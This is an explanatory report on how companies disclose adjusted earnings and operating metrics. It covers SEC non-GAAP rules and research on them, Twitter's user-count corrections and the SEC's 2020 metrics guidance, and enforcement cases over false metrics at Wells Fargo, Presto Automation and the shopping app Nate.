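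Another answer from 2022 departs further from the original 2003 rule, which relied on the reconciliation to let investors judge for themselves. The staff wrote that some measures could mislead investors so badly that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment would not correct the false impression. But these answers are staff interpretations, and most depend on a company's circumstances, so they are not a list of permitted exclusions.

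### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The December 2022 answers were still the latest at the end of 2025, according to Free Writings' *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2025) and remarks by SEC officials at an accounting conference that December. *SEC Officials* (Ho, 2025) reports from the conference that companies sometimes defend a measure by arguing that management uses it or that investors expect it. The officials said that neither reason generally overcomes the prohibitions in Regulation G. They expect a company to remove an objectionable measure from its next report, including the earlier periods shown for comparison, unless there is too little time before publication.

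In 2026 the SEC began to look for disclosure rules to cut. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, intended to remove immaterial and overly prescriptive requirements. The review could include Item 10(e), which is part of that regulation. The duty to reconcile is safer because Congress ordered it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the SEC cannot repeal.

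An SEC proposal of May 2026 could affect adjusted earnings without changing either rule. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) says companies could choose to file one half-year report instead of three quarterly ones. Mondaq's *Q2 2026 Accounting Advisory Guide* (2026) notes that they could still announce first- and third-quarter results in earnings releases. Investors might then see an adjusted figure reconciled to a GAAP figure for those quarters, but have no full quarterly report later to check either against. In November 2026 this was still a proposal, and A&O Shearman expected the first final rules of the SEC's programme in early 2027.

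### Whether the exclusions improved

Early studies found that companies published fewer adjusted figures just after Regulation G. Black, Christensen and colleagues summarize several of these studies in *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings*. Marques (2006) collected companies' disclosures by hand and found that adjusted earnings became less common. Entwistle, Feltham and Mbagwu (2006) found that exclusions became rarer and smaller. Heflin and Hsu (2008) used I/B/E/S data and found declines in exclusions of both special items and recurring costs, along with a modest fall in how often adjusted earnings met or beat analysts' forecasts.

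Regulation G covered almost all US public companies at once, so researchers had no good comparison group. The 2001 recession had produced many write-offs, and exclusions would probably have become less common as the recession ended, even without a new rule. According to Jo and Yang, Marques found that adjusted measures other than earnings declined after the SEC's 2001 warning, while adjusted earnings declined only after Regulation G. The end of the recession doesn't explain this difference in timing as easily.

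The decline also had a downside. Heflin and Hsu found that the rule discouraged companies that used adjusted earnings to look better, but also companies that used them to show which part of their profit would last.

Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) studied the quality of exclusions, meaning how far the excluded costs really were one-offs. They found that quality improved after the SEC intervened, partly because the companies that stopped reporting adjusted earnings had made poorer exclusions beforehand. But the quality of special items, which had been the more trustworthy kind of exclusion in the 1990s, got worse. This suggests that some managers had begun to record ordinary costs as special items. If so, a reconciliation would show the new label but not the nature of the cost.

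Black and colleagues followed companies for longer and used two tests of aggressive reporting, both based on the companies' own press releases. Suppose a company excludes 2 cents of depreciation and publishes adjusted earnings of 12 cents a share. Analysts had forecast 11 cents, and I/B/E/S records 10 cents because analysts did not accept the exclusion. The company fails the first test because it left out a recurring cost that analysts counted. It fails the second because it beat the forecast only by leaving out that cost. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that published adjusted earnings were less likely to fail the first test, and there was some evidence that they were less likely to fail the second.

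Both tests measure companies against the analysts' judgement. If analysts gradually accept an exclusion that a company keeps making, the company stops failing the tests without changing anything. The results therefore show that managers moved closer to analysts, which doesn't necessarily mean the adjusted figures became more accurate.

The types of excluded cost changed as well. Companies became less likely to exclude depreciation and amortization, but more likely to exclude taxes, interest and pay in shares. Accounting rules changed in the same years, which makes the shift harder to interpret. From 2002, companies no longer had to spread the cost of goodwill (the premium they pay when they buy another business) over many years, so they had less amortization to exclude. Until mid-2005, they could leave pay in shares out of GAAP earnings and disclose it in a footnote, but after that they had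 to count it as an expense. Black and colleagues think this partly explains why more companies excluded it from adjusted earnings.

Regulation G also has no effect on a company that publishes no adjusted figure. Two 2014 studies, one by Baumker and colleagues and one by Curtis, McVay and Whipple, found that some companies opportunistically did not publish adjusted earnings when a one-off gain had raised their GAAP earnings. The staff's 2016 warning about charges and gains does not cover these companies, because it concerns published measures.

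### Letters to individual companies

The SEC reviews each listed company's reports at least once every three years and writes to companies whose disclosures raise questions. In these letters it can distinguish an honest exclusion from a misleading one, which a general rule cannot do. Jo and Yang tested whether the letters from 2004 to 2016 made this distinction. Their main sample contains 5,958 annual and quarterly reports that drew a letter, and in 1,615 cases, or 27 percent, the letter commented on non-GAAP measures. They also compared 604 earnings releases that drew such comments with 674 that did not.

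Companies were more likely to receive a comment on their adjusted figures if they had poor GAAP results, placed adjusted earnings near the headline, or published a complete income statement of adjusted figures. The likelihood did not depend on the size of the exclusions, or on whether the adjustments turned a loss into a profit or a decline into an increase, although such reversals are the most likely to change an investor's impression.

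Jo and Yang studied the letters' effect by comparing changes at companies that received non-GAAP comments with changes at companies that received comments on other subjects. Companies in the first group were more likely to stop using adjusted measures. Those that kept them moved adjusted earnings further from the headline, dropped the adjusted income statements and wrote more about their measures. The study measured this extra writing by counting uses of the phrase "non-GAAP", which is weak evidence of better explanations. The amount they excluded from adjusted earnings did not change significantly.

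The letters thus changed how companies presented their figures more than how they calculated them. This may be a failure of supervision, or many of the large exclusions may have been justified. A company that closes a whole division, for example, can exclude a very large cost that will not recur. Jo and Yang measured how much companies excluded, but settling the question would require knowing whether the same costs recurred later.

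The number of comment letters also depends on how much time the SEC's staff has. EY's *Highlights of trends in 2025 SEC staff comment letters* (2025) reports that the total fell in the year to June 2025, after two years of high volume. Adjusted figures were still a frequent subject, as Ho reported.

### How many companies adjust their earnings now

The number of companies reporting adjusted earnings fell only temporarily. Black and colleagues cite studies from 2012 that found a significant increase since 2003, and Jo and Yang said the practice was at a historical high. The newest count, Calcbench's *72 percent of S&P 500 companies reported adjusted earnings in 2025* (2026), found that 361 companies in the index adjusted their net income or earnings per share for the 2025 financial year. Their combined adjusted net income was $271 billion higher than their combined GAAP net income.

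The nearest equivalent from before the rule is the Wall Street Journal's count for the second quarter of 2001, when 300 companies, or 60 percent of the index, left out expenses. The increase from 60 to 72 percent probably overstates the change, because Calcbench also includes companies whose adjustments lowered their earnings. Adjusted net income was above GAAP net income at 87 percent of the companies Calcbench counted, or about 63 percent of the index (314 companies). The Journal's count also covers a single quarter, while Calcbench's covers a full year. The counts suggest that the largest companies returned to roughly their old level of using adjusted figures, or somewhat above it. The steep growth that researchers report since 2003 started from a low point and includes many smaller companies.

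Outsiders can clearly find out more than they could before Regulation G. Calcbench, a company that sells data from SEC filings, produced its count with students from Suffolk University, who collected the adjustments and analysed what they were for. They could see, for example, that companies added $26.5 billion to their 2024 earnings to remove net investment losses, but subtracted $7.9 billion in 2025 to remove net gains. Before 2003, companies did not have to publish the table needed to calculate this.

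Even with the added information, investors have not rejected the exclusions. Christensen and colleagues found that, from 2003 to 2020, share prices responded favourably to larger exclusions, and throughout that period almost every US company with an adjusted figure had to reconcile it. A company that follows the disclosure rules therefore has little reason to exclude less, whether investors checked the exclusions or trusted them.

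## Twitter's user counts and the SEC's 2020 guidance on metrics

User counts have no corresponding accounting figure, so readers cannot check them with a reconciliation. Twitter (now X) is a useful example because it corrected its published user counts in 2017 and 2022, and replaced its headline metric between those corrections.

Until 2019, Twitter's headline metric was monthly active users, the number of users who had logged in at least once in the previous 30 days through its website, an app, text messages or a registered outside service. ITBusiness.ca's *Twitter has been overstating the size of its user base since 2014* called it the company's most important metric.

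### The correction of 2017

On 26 October 2017, Twitter told shareholders that it had been overstating its user count since the last quarter of 2014. It had owned Digits, a software kit that let other companies' apps verify their users by text message. The messages passed through Twitter's systems, and Twitter counted some of these people as its own users even though they had done nothing on Twitter.

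Twitter overstated its user count by 1 or 2 million a quarter, less than 1 percent of the 330 million it reported for the third quarter of 2017. It corrected three of the eleven affected quarters. It could not correct those before the last quarter of 2016 because of its data retention policies, according to MediaPost's *Twitter Restates User Count, Wrongly Attributed 3rd-Party App Audiences* (2017). CBS News' *Twitter says it overstated user numbers for three years* reported that the shares rose in early trading. Twitter had also beaten analysts' forecasts that morning, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the correction.

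### From monthly to daily users

By February 2018, Twitter was also advertising 12 percent growth in daily users over the year, but it declined to say how many it had (Morris, 2018). Analysts objected that the percentage meant little on its own.

In its shareholder letter of 7 February 2019, Twitter (2019) reported 126 million "monetizable daily active users" for the last quarter of 2018, 9 percent more than a year earlier. It also announced that it would stop publishing monthly users after one more quarter. Monthly users had fallen to 321 million, 9 million fewer than a year earlier, and eMarketer's *Four Takeaways from Twitter’s Q4 Earnings* noted that this was the third quarterly fall in a row. In its April letter, Twitter (2019) gave the last monthly count, 330 million, which was 9 million more than in the previous quarter but 6 million fewer than a year earlier.

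A monetizable daily active user is someone who logs in on a given day through twitter.com or a Twitter app that can show advertisements. Twitter averages the daily counts over the quarter. It introduced the name in 2019 but had calculated its "daily active users" the same way since the first quarter of 2016. Before then, its published ratios of daily to monthly users included people on apps that could not show advertisements and covered only selected markets. Forrester's *Social Media Q4 Earnings Roundup* mistakenly, though understandably, described the 2019 renaming as Twitter dropping its traditional daily count for a new one.

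### Closer to revenue, or a way to hide a decline

Twitter said it would stop reporting monthly active users (MAUs) because its goal was to be useful to people every day and to earn money from that use. AdExchanger's *MAUs Are Falling, And Twitter’s Going To Stop Reporting On Them* concluded that the company had something to hide.

There is a good argument that daily users track advertising revenue more closely than monthly users do. Suppose a network has five users who visit every day and five who visit once a month. It has ten monthly users and an average of about 5.2 daily users. If the five occasional visitors leave, monthly users fall by half and daily users by only 3 percent. Advertising revenue would hardly fall, since those visitors saw few advertisements. Something similar may have happened at Twitter, which attributed the decline in its monthly users partly to sending fewer email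 notifications. Such emails probably matter most for people who rarely visit.

If daily users were closer to revenue, they should have moved with it more closely than monthly users did. The two letters of 2019 allow a rough test:

| Change on a year earlier | Monthly users | Daily users | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Q4 2018 | −3% | +5% | +24% |
| Other countries, Q4 2018 | −3% | +11% | +21% |
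| United States, Q1 2019 | −2% | +8% | +26% |
| Other countries, Q1 2019 | −2% | +12% | +10% |

Daily users at least moved in the same direction as revenue, but they were a poor guide to how fast it grew, because in both quarters daily users grew faster abroad while advertising revenue grew faster in the United States. In the last quarter of 2018, Twitter earned about $16 of advertising revenue per daily user in the United States and less than $4 elsewhere. About ten million of the eleven million daily users it added over the year were abroad.

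Most of the revenue growth came from each user responding to more advertisements. Daily users grew by only 9 percent, while clicks and other responses to advertisements rose by 33 percent. That rise and a 7 percent fall in the price of each response roughly account for the 23 percent growth in advertising revenue.

Twitter replaced a shrinking measure with a growing one and stopped publishing the old series, so the timing fits the suspicion that it wanted to hide a weak trend. But Twitter did not tailor the new measure's definition for the occasion, and it said that other companies used a broader definition, which would have given it a larger number. It also published eight quarters of figures showing that growth in daily users had slowed from 14 percent in early 2017 to 9 percent in late 2018.

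Growth in the measure Twitter had picked rose in every quarter of 2019, from 11 to 21 percent, and reached 34 percent in the second quarter of 2020, according to Twitter's *Q4 and Fiscal Year 2020 Letter to Shareholders* (2021). This also counts against the idea that the measure merely looked good in the year Twitter picked it, because its growth should then have fallen back. The pandemic may explain much of the growth in 2020, but not the acceleration in 2019.

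The monthly counts were already public, so readers could compare the two measures over the nine quarters to March 2019. Twitter did not conceal the decline in monthly users up to that point, but readers could not see whether it continued. The preference for daily users justifies making them the headline figure but does not explain why Twitter stopped publishing the monthly count, since publishing both would have taken almost no extra effort. Twitter said it dropped the monthly count because it wanted outsiders to follow a single metric.

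Other companies have given similar explanations for dropping a metric. When Netflix announced in 2024 that it would stop publishing subscriber numbers the following year, Matteo Arena of Marquette University said in Marketplace's *As companies mature, they change the metrics they disclose to investors* (2024) that a company like Netflix can raise revenue and profits without adding subscribers. That is plausible for a mature business, but a company that simply expects bad numbers could give the same explanation.

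Research on a related decision suggests that companies often stop reporting a metric because the numbers are bad. In *To Guide or Not to Guide*, Houston, Lev and Tucker studied companies that stopped forecasting their quarterly earnings and found that the major cause was poor performance, such as falling earnings or failure to meet analysts' forecasts. This is only indirect evidence about metrics, because a forecast commits managers in a way that a count of past users does not.

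### What the SEC expects of a metric

In January 2020, the SEC published guidance on metrics that companies define themselves. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), also known as release 33-10751, concerns the part of an annual or quarterly report in which managers explain the results. Daily and monthly active users are among its examples. When a company includes a metric there, the SEC generally expects it to provide:

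- a clear definition of the metric and of how the company calculates it
- the reasons why the metric is useful to investors
- an explanation of how management uses the metric to run or monitor the business

The company should also consider whether the metric would mislead investors who didn't know the estimates and assumptions behind it. If the company changes how it calculates or presents the metric, it should consider disclosing the change, the reason for it, and its effect on both the new figures and those already published. If the change is significant, the company may need to recalculate earlier figures using the new method. If the metric is material, the company should consider whether its internal controls can keep the metric accurate and consistent.

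The guidance interprets duties that companies already had. It requires no audit and sets no common definition of any metric. In much of it, the SEC asks companies only to "consider" a disclosure, and only where the matter is material. A developer that put a count of AI-written code in this part of its report would have to meet the same expectations but could still choose what to count.

The SEC also did not address what a company should do when it stops publishing a metric. It did repeat its older advice that companies should consider whether the key variables they use to manage the business are material to investors, and must disclose them if they are. This could make it hard for a company to drop a metric its managers still rely on, but outsiders rarely know which metrics those are.

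Only the last two steps in the Twitter sequence came after the guidance. The table shows how it bears on each step:

| Step | Relevant guidance | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of monthly users, 2017 | Controls and recalculation | Closer attention to controls; Twitter had already recalculated the quarters it could |
| Growth in daily users without a number, 2018 | Definition and calculation | A clear definition, but not necessarily the number |
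| New headline metric, 2019 | Definition, usefulness and use by management | Little, because Twitter had explained all three |
| End of the monthly count, 2019 | Key variables that managers use | None, unless managers still relied on the count |
| Correction of daily users, 2022 | Controls and recalculation | Twitter recalculated five quarters, and the SEC's staff asked about controls |
| Estimate of spam accounts, 2022 | Estimates and assumptions | The staff asked for the method |

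### The correction of 2022 and the SEC's questions

On 28 April 2022, shortly after agreeing to sell itself to Elon Musk, Twitter disclosed that it had overstated its daily users for three years. In March 2019 it had introduced a feature that let people link several accounts and switch between them. Twitter intended to count accounts, so a person who used two accounts in a day counted as two daily users. But when a person used their main account, Twitter mistakenly counted all the linked accounts too, even if the person had not used them.

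Twitter overstated its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) by 1.4 million in the last quarter of 2020 and by 1.9 million in the last quarter of 2021, according to Shacknews' *Twitter (TWTR) Q1 2022 results reveal incorrect mDAU stats* (2022). The annual growth rate between those quarters is about 13 percent with or without the error.

The correction did affect comparisons with the following quarter. Social Media Today compared the new figure of 229 million users with the uncorrected 217 million and reported an increase of 12 million. The increase from the corrected figure was about 14 million.

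As in 2017, Twitter no longer had the data to correct the whole series. It corrected five of the twelve affected quarters and estimated that the error in the others was probably no larger. The SEC's 2020 guidance does not say how long a company should keep the data behind a metric, although the company needs that data to recalculate earlier periods.

On 15 June 2022, the SEC's staff wrote to Twitter to ask how an error could last three years if the company's controls were effective. They also asked for the material parts of the method and assumptions behind Twitter's statement that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its daily users.

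The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022) replied on Twitter's behalf a week later. Data scientists had found the error in March 2022 while looking into possible new features for secondary accounts. Twitter considered the error immaterial because it was less than 1 percent of daily users in the corrected quarters, did not change the trend and did not affect the financial statements. The company therefore concluded that its controls were effective.

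This answer shows that the error was small, but gives less evidence about the controls. Under US rules, a control can be materially weak if it leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error, even if none has occurred. Twitter found this error by chance, and the letter describes no check that would have caught a larger one.

According to the letter, trained reviewers check thousands of randomly chosen accounts for spam each quarter. Several people judge each account independently, using public activity and private data such as registration details. Random sampling on this scale is fairly precise. With 3,000 accounts and a true spam share of 5 percent, for example, the estimate would fall within about 0.8 percentage points of the true share 95 percent of the time. The bigger uncertainty is in what the reviewers count as spam, and outsiders cannot repeat their work without the private data.

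The 5 percent figure for spam is also only an upper limit. It would allow almost 11 million spam accounts in the last quarter of 2021, more than five times the linked-account error, and the same limit can apply from year to year while the actual share changes. If the share of spam had risen from 1 to 4 percent during 2021, genuine accounts would have grown by about 10 percent instead of the reported 13. There is no evidence that this happened, but nothing Twitter published rules it out.

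Twitter declined to include details of its sampling in its reports because it did not consider them material to investors. Its chief executive had already described the method in tweets in May. CTV News' *Twitter was questioned by US SEC over bots, user numbers in June* (2022) reported that a whistleblower had since questioned whether the company had an incentive to measure spam properly. The SEC's questions do not confirm that suspicion. Business Standard noted that such questions can be routine and that it was unclear whether the SEC had opened a formal investigation.

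### Whether operating metrics inform investors

Metrics with loose definitions could still be useful. Givoly, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings*, using analysts' forecasts from 2005 to 2016 of 28 metrics at 659 airlines, retailers, oil and gas companies and drug makers. As in the studies of adjusted earnings, they compared surprises, meaning differences between the reported figures and the forecasts, with share returns over the three days around each announcement. They also accounted for surprises in earnings and revenue, which companies usually announce at the same time.

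They combined the three metrics that analysts followed most in each industry. Companies in the top third of surprises on these metrics had returns 2.7 percentage points higher than those in the bottom third. The difference was 5.4 points for earnings surprises and 2.2 points for revenue surprises, so investors learned about as much from the metrics as from revenue. The effect was largest in retail and not statistically significant among drug makers. Individually, only 8 of the 28 metrics added information beyond earnings and revenue, and about 3 would have appeared to do so by chance.

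The study also examined what happens when companies explain a metric badly or redefine it. Its example is same-store sales, the growth in sales at shops that have been open for some minimum period. A retailer can change this figure by choosing a different minimum. Suppose it has 100 old shops with steady sales of $1 million each, and 20 second-year shops whose sales rise from $0.5 million to $0.7 million each. Same-store sales are flat if shops count only after two years, but grow by 3.6 percent if they count after one.

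Givoly and colleagues read more than 1,300 annual reports to see how retailers defined the figure. In 14 percent of company quarters, the retailer did not explain its calculation. When it did, the definition had changed from the previous year 9 percent of the time. The minimum period ranged from 12 to 24 months.

Share prices reacted much less to same-store sales when the retailer gave no explanation. The difference in returns between the top and bottom thirds of surprises was 4.8 percentage points with an explanation and 1.4 points without one. A changed definition did not affect the share price reaction. But analysts, who normally raised their earnings forecasts after a good surprise, on average did not do so in years when the definition had changed.

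These results support the SEC's request for definitions more strongly than its request to explain changes, because the evidence on changes comes only from analysts' forecasts. Retailers that explain their calculations may differ in other ways that make investors trust them more. The study does not show how informative user counts are, since it left out technology companies for lack of forecasts.

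Givoly and colleagues mention a 2018 case in which the SEC brought proceedings against two companies that sold web hosting and email marketing. The companies had inflated their subscriber growth by changing the definition of a "paying subscriber", and the case ended in a settlement.

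## False operating figures: Wells Fargo, Presto Automation and Nate

Twitter's errors were less than 1 percent of its user counts, and the company corrected them itself. US authorities have brought far more serious cases over the operating metrics of the bank Wells Fargo, the restaurant technology company Presto Automation and the shopping app start-up Nate. Wells Fargo admitted the facts of its case. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty, and the claims against him are still allegations.

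### The cross-sell ratio at Wells Fargo

From at least 2000 until the third quarter of 2016, Wells Fargo published a "cross-sell metric" for its retail arm, the Community Bank:

cross-sell ratio = accounts and other products ÷ retail bank households

A household with a checking account, a savings account and a debit card added three products to the count. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Wells Fargo accepted as true when it settled in February 2020, explains why the ratio mattered. The Community Bank earned more than half of the company's revenue. Wells Fargo told investors that selling more products to existing customers was the foundation of its business model, and presented the rising ratio as proof that the strategy worked. Growth in the ratio also affected some executives' pay.

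The ratio would have been a sensible measure if Wells Fargo had sold customers only what they needed, as it said it did, because people rarely open more accounts at a bank they dislike. But the Community Bank's leaders raised their sales goals nearly every year until 2013, and managers judged staff by the number of products they sold. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised Wells Fargo, later alleged that managers monitored employees daily or even hourly and threatened to dismiss those who fell short.

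By about 2010, people in various parts of the Community Bank thought the goals were far too high to reach by selling products that customers wanted. Thousands of employees resorted to what the bank called "gaming". Some forged signatures and opened accounts in customers' names without asking them. Others talked customers, friends or relatives into opening accounts they would never use. From 2002 to 2016, Wells Fargo opened millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and products and collected millions of dollars in fees and interest it had no right to.

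### How a target changes the work it measures

The sales goals were closely linked to the published ratio because every extra product sold to an existing customer raised it. In October 2012 a risk officer asked why the head of the Community Bank was making a plan that everyone knew was unattainable. A colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

When nobody's job depends on the number of accounts, accounts exist mainly because customers want them, so the number reflects customer demand. Once employees need the sales, they have their own reason to open accounts. Customers want a limited number of products, and the further a sales goal rises above that number, the more of the count comes from employees' need to meet the goal. This effect is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops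 being a good measure.

Wells Fargo gave sales credit for some products only if there were signs that the customer was using them. According to the Department of Justice, employees learned to produce those signs as well:

| Condition or check | What some employees did |
|---|---|
| A new account had to receive a minimum deposit | Moved money from the customer's other accounts, often without consent |
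| A bill payment service had to have made a payment | Encouraged customers to make a token payment |
| An online banking profile required an activated debit card | Created a PIN for a card the customer had not asked for |
| The bank surveyed customers about their satisfaction | Replaced the customer's phone number or email address |

A stricter definition therefore helps little if the people whose work it measures can also manufacture the evidence.

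False sales in one year also raised the goals for the next, because the leaders set goals as growth on past sales and rarely considered how many of those sales were false. Suppose a branch can make 1,000 honest sales every year and its goal rises by 5 percent annually. In the first year the goal is 1,050, so the staff fake 50 sales. By the fifth year the goal is 1,276, and they have to fake 276 sales, or 22 percent of the total. A rising target can therefore widen the gap between reported and honest sales every year, unlike the practice of picking the most flattering of several measures.

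The bank's independent directors reached a similar conclusion after commissioning 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Board Report* identifies the root cause as a distorted sales culture and performance management system, combined with aggressive sales management. The Community Bank's leaders had long blamed individual employees. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed over 5,300 people for breaches of sales ethics, almost all of them in the branches, but it largely kept the goals that had produced the breaches.

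The OCC alleged that the pressure to meet sales targets also led to more legitimate sales than the bank would otherwise have made, which helps explain why executives kept it up. Employees could also raise the ratio without fraud, since persuading a customer to accept a useless second savings account usually broke no law. Similarly, a programmer with a quota for AI-written code could meet it with code that nobody needs.

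### What Wells Fargo told investors

In 2015 the Community Bank's leaders began to develop an alternative measure called "active cross-sell". They found that customers had not used as many as 10 percent of the counted products in the previous 12 months. This figure doesn't measure how many accounts were fake, because some customers forget a debit card they once wanted, and an employee could make a fake account look active by moving money into it.

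The growth of the ratio was much more distorted than its level. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo & Company* (2020) breaks down the rise of 0.11 products per household during 2013. Accounts for sending money abroad, which Wells Fargo had begun to count without telling investors, added 0.04. The other 0.07 came from products that had been inactive for at least a year. Active products of the kinds it already counted contributed nothing to the growth, yet the bank announced a record in its annual report. The bank was able to separate active products from inactive ones, since it excluded inactive accounts when it added the money-transfer product.

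When the Community Bank finally tightened its controls, sales growth slowed. The ratio flattened in the second quarter of 2014 and fell in the third. Less gaming made the bank look less successful, and the bank could not have explained this honestly without revealing the gaming. When asked about the slowdown at an investor conference in May 2014, the head of the Community Bank gave harmless explanations and did not mention the controls.

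The SEC's staff had also asked Wells Fargo how it calculated the ratio. In January 2015 the bank replied that it counted "products used" by customers, although it had previously referred only to products per household. The SEC found the word "used" misleading because executives knew that many of the products were not in use. The bank considered publishing the active measure but never did, partly because executives feared investors would ask about its past sales practices.

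In its 2020 order, the SEC concluded that Wells Fargo had committed fraud from 2012 to 2016. The bank paid a $500 million penalty as part of a $3 billion settlement with the SEC and the Department of Justice, and the SEC (2020) said it would return the penalty to investors. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, had signed statements vouching for the bank's reports. InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells Fargo CEO Stumpf to pay $2.5 million in SEC settlement* reports that he settled without admitting wrongdoing, and quotes the SEC's enforcement director as saying that executives who promote a key performance metric must do so "fully and accurately". Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the Community Bank, later agreed to pay $3 million, according to Finextra's *SEC hits former Wells Fargo community bank lead with $3 million fine*.

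### Presto's orders "without intervention"

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In investor presentations from January 2022 to January 2023, it claimed that the system completed 95 to 99 percent of orders automatically at its largest customer's restaurants. It called this rate both "automated order completion" and "non-intervention". In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company also claimed that the system eliminated human order taking.

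According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), people entered every order placed through the first version of Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022. Software converted the customer's speech to text and displayed it to a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the system converted the confirmation back to speech. With a newer version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, people still entered about 70 percent of orders.

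Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. Under that definition, workers abroad could enter every order and the non-intervention rate could still be 100 percent. Even so, Presto did not reach its advertised rate everywhere. In December 2023 it disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85 percent and that only some reached 95 percent.

Before September 2022, every unit in use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, which also supplied the automation rates that Presto reported. Presto did not verify these rates and described the technology as its own. The SEC's order shows that Presto misled investors about whose technology it was, but it does not show the true automation rate, because the SEC did not establish how many of the customers' orders people had entered.

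Presto executives knew the wording was a problem. In October 2022 one warned colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody supervised the system. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising 95 percent accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* reported that in August 2023 Presto still claimed its system took more than 95 percent of orders "without any human intervention". That claim does not fit even Presto's own narrow definition.

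Presto began to correct its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that it used off-site workers. In November it said that over 70 percent of orders required these workers. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that all orders elsewhere required them.

The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had made materially misleading statements while selling shares and had no established process for checking its filings. The SEC ordered the company to stop such violations but did not fine it, after considering its financial condition, corrections and cooperation. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares.

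### Nate's automation rate

Nate promised that shoppers could buy from any online shop with one tap while AI filled in the forms. The SEC (2025) alleges that an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person currently had to step in. He answered that automation succeeded in 93 to 97 percent of cases, and in more than 99 percent on the sites Nate's target customers used most. According to the complaint, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually all orders by hand.

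Saniger qualified his answer by excluding problems such as failed credit cards and assuming a user base that represented the whole world. The court may have to decide whether he was describing actual orders or how the software would perform in principle. However, the investor had asked about the failure rate "today", and the SEC alleges that Nate did not have a working AI model.

In June 2021 an employee wrote to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate completed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his shares. In all, the company raised over $42 million.

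Federal prosecutors filed criminal charges against Saniger in April 2025, at the same time as the SEC's civil case. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the indictment alleges that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders quickly. A successful test purchase therefore did not show whether software or a person had filled in the form.

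*The Information*, a technology news site, questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Its sources said people handled between 60 and 100 percent of orders in 2021, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*. That range is compatible with the alleged automation rate of zero in June 2021, because Nate began using bots for a significant share of orders that autumn. The bots were simpler programs that could only handle websites on which Nate had trained them. Saniger had told investors that Nate did not rely on bots, so the authorities do not accept this later automation as a defence.

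White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* reports that, after the article appeared, Saniger allegedly told investors that people helped only with tasks such as payment risk, training data and unusual orders. Nate could not raise more money and closed in January 2023, leaving investors with almost nothing.

In June 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel said both cases were still at an early stage. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) lists pretrial motions due in September and a status conference on 5 November in the criminal case. The firm calls this the first case over claims about AI to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

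### Who knew the true figures, and how they came out

In all three cases, people inside the company had better information than investors did:

| | Wells Fargo | Presto | Nate (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Senior leaders of the Community Bank | Several senior executives | Saniger and his automation engineers |
| How it came out | A newspaper report in October 2013; settlements in September 2016 revealed the scale | The company's own filings from October 2023, after the SEC began investigating | A news article in June 2022 |
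| How long that took | 11 years after leaders first learned of gaming, 14 until the scale was public | Almost two years after the first misleading statement | Over two years after the stated rate |
| From first disclosure to SEC action | Over six years | 15 months | Almost three years |

The first public sign of the cheating at Wells Fargo was a Los Angeles Times report that the bank had dismissed some 30 employees for cheating on sales goals, according to The Wealth Advisor's *SEC charges Wells Fargo executives including former CEO*. Investors could have taken this for a local problem. When they learned the scale of the cheating in 2016, the company's market value fell by about $7.8 billion.

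Asking the companies directly did not work well. Wells Fargo gave a misleading answer when the SEC's staff asked about its calculation, and Saniger allegedly did the same when an investor asked for his failure rate. The SEC's 2020 guidance calls for a clear definition of each metric, but Wells Fargo's definition itself contained the misleading word. Financial audits were not designed to catch these problems either.

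Outsiders learned that these metrics were false because a journalist or an investigator obtained information from inside the companies. Cases where nobody did are missing from the record, so the delays in the table may be shorter than typical, and the three cases cannot show how many published metrics are false.

### Why a false number is easier to punish than vague praise

The SEC relied mainly on the same general ban on misleading investors that it had used against Trump Hotels. The ban applies to private companies such as Nate when they sell shares, even if they don't have to file the reports that the SEC's guidance on metrics covers. The SEC must show that a statement was material and either false or misleading. For the kind of fraud it found at Wells Fargo, it must also show that someone knew this or recklessly ignored it. The provision it used against Presto requires only negligence.

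Vague praise usually fails the first two tests. Presto called itself a leader in drive-through voice automation, and the SEC did not include that phrase among the misleading statements. Counting orders could not prove the phrase wrong, because "leader" might refer to sales, technology or ambition. Reasonable investors also give such words little weight, because they expect companies to boast. US courts call such praise puffery and generally do not treat it as fraud.

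A claim that 95 percent of orders need no human help can be checked against order records, and it affects what the business is worth. If it is true, the company pays people to handle 50 of every 1,000 orders, but if every order needs help, it pays them to handle 20 times as many. An analyst who covered Presto had understood its rates to count only orders completed without any human involvement, and would have considered the truth material to his or her rating of the shares. A specific figure also makes it easier to prove what executives knew, because messages and dashboards may show a different one.

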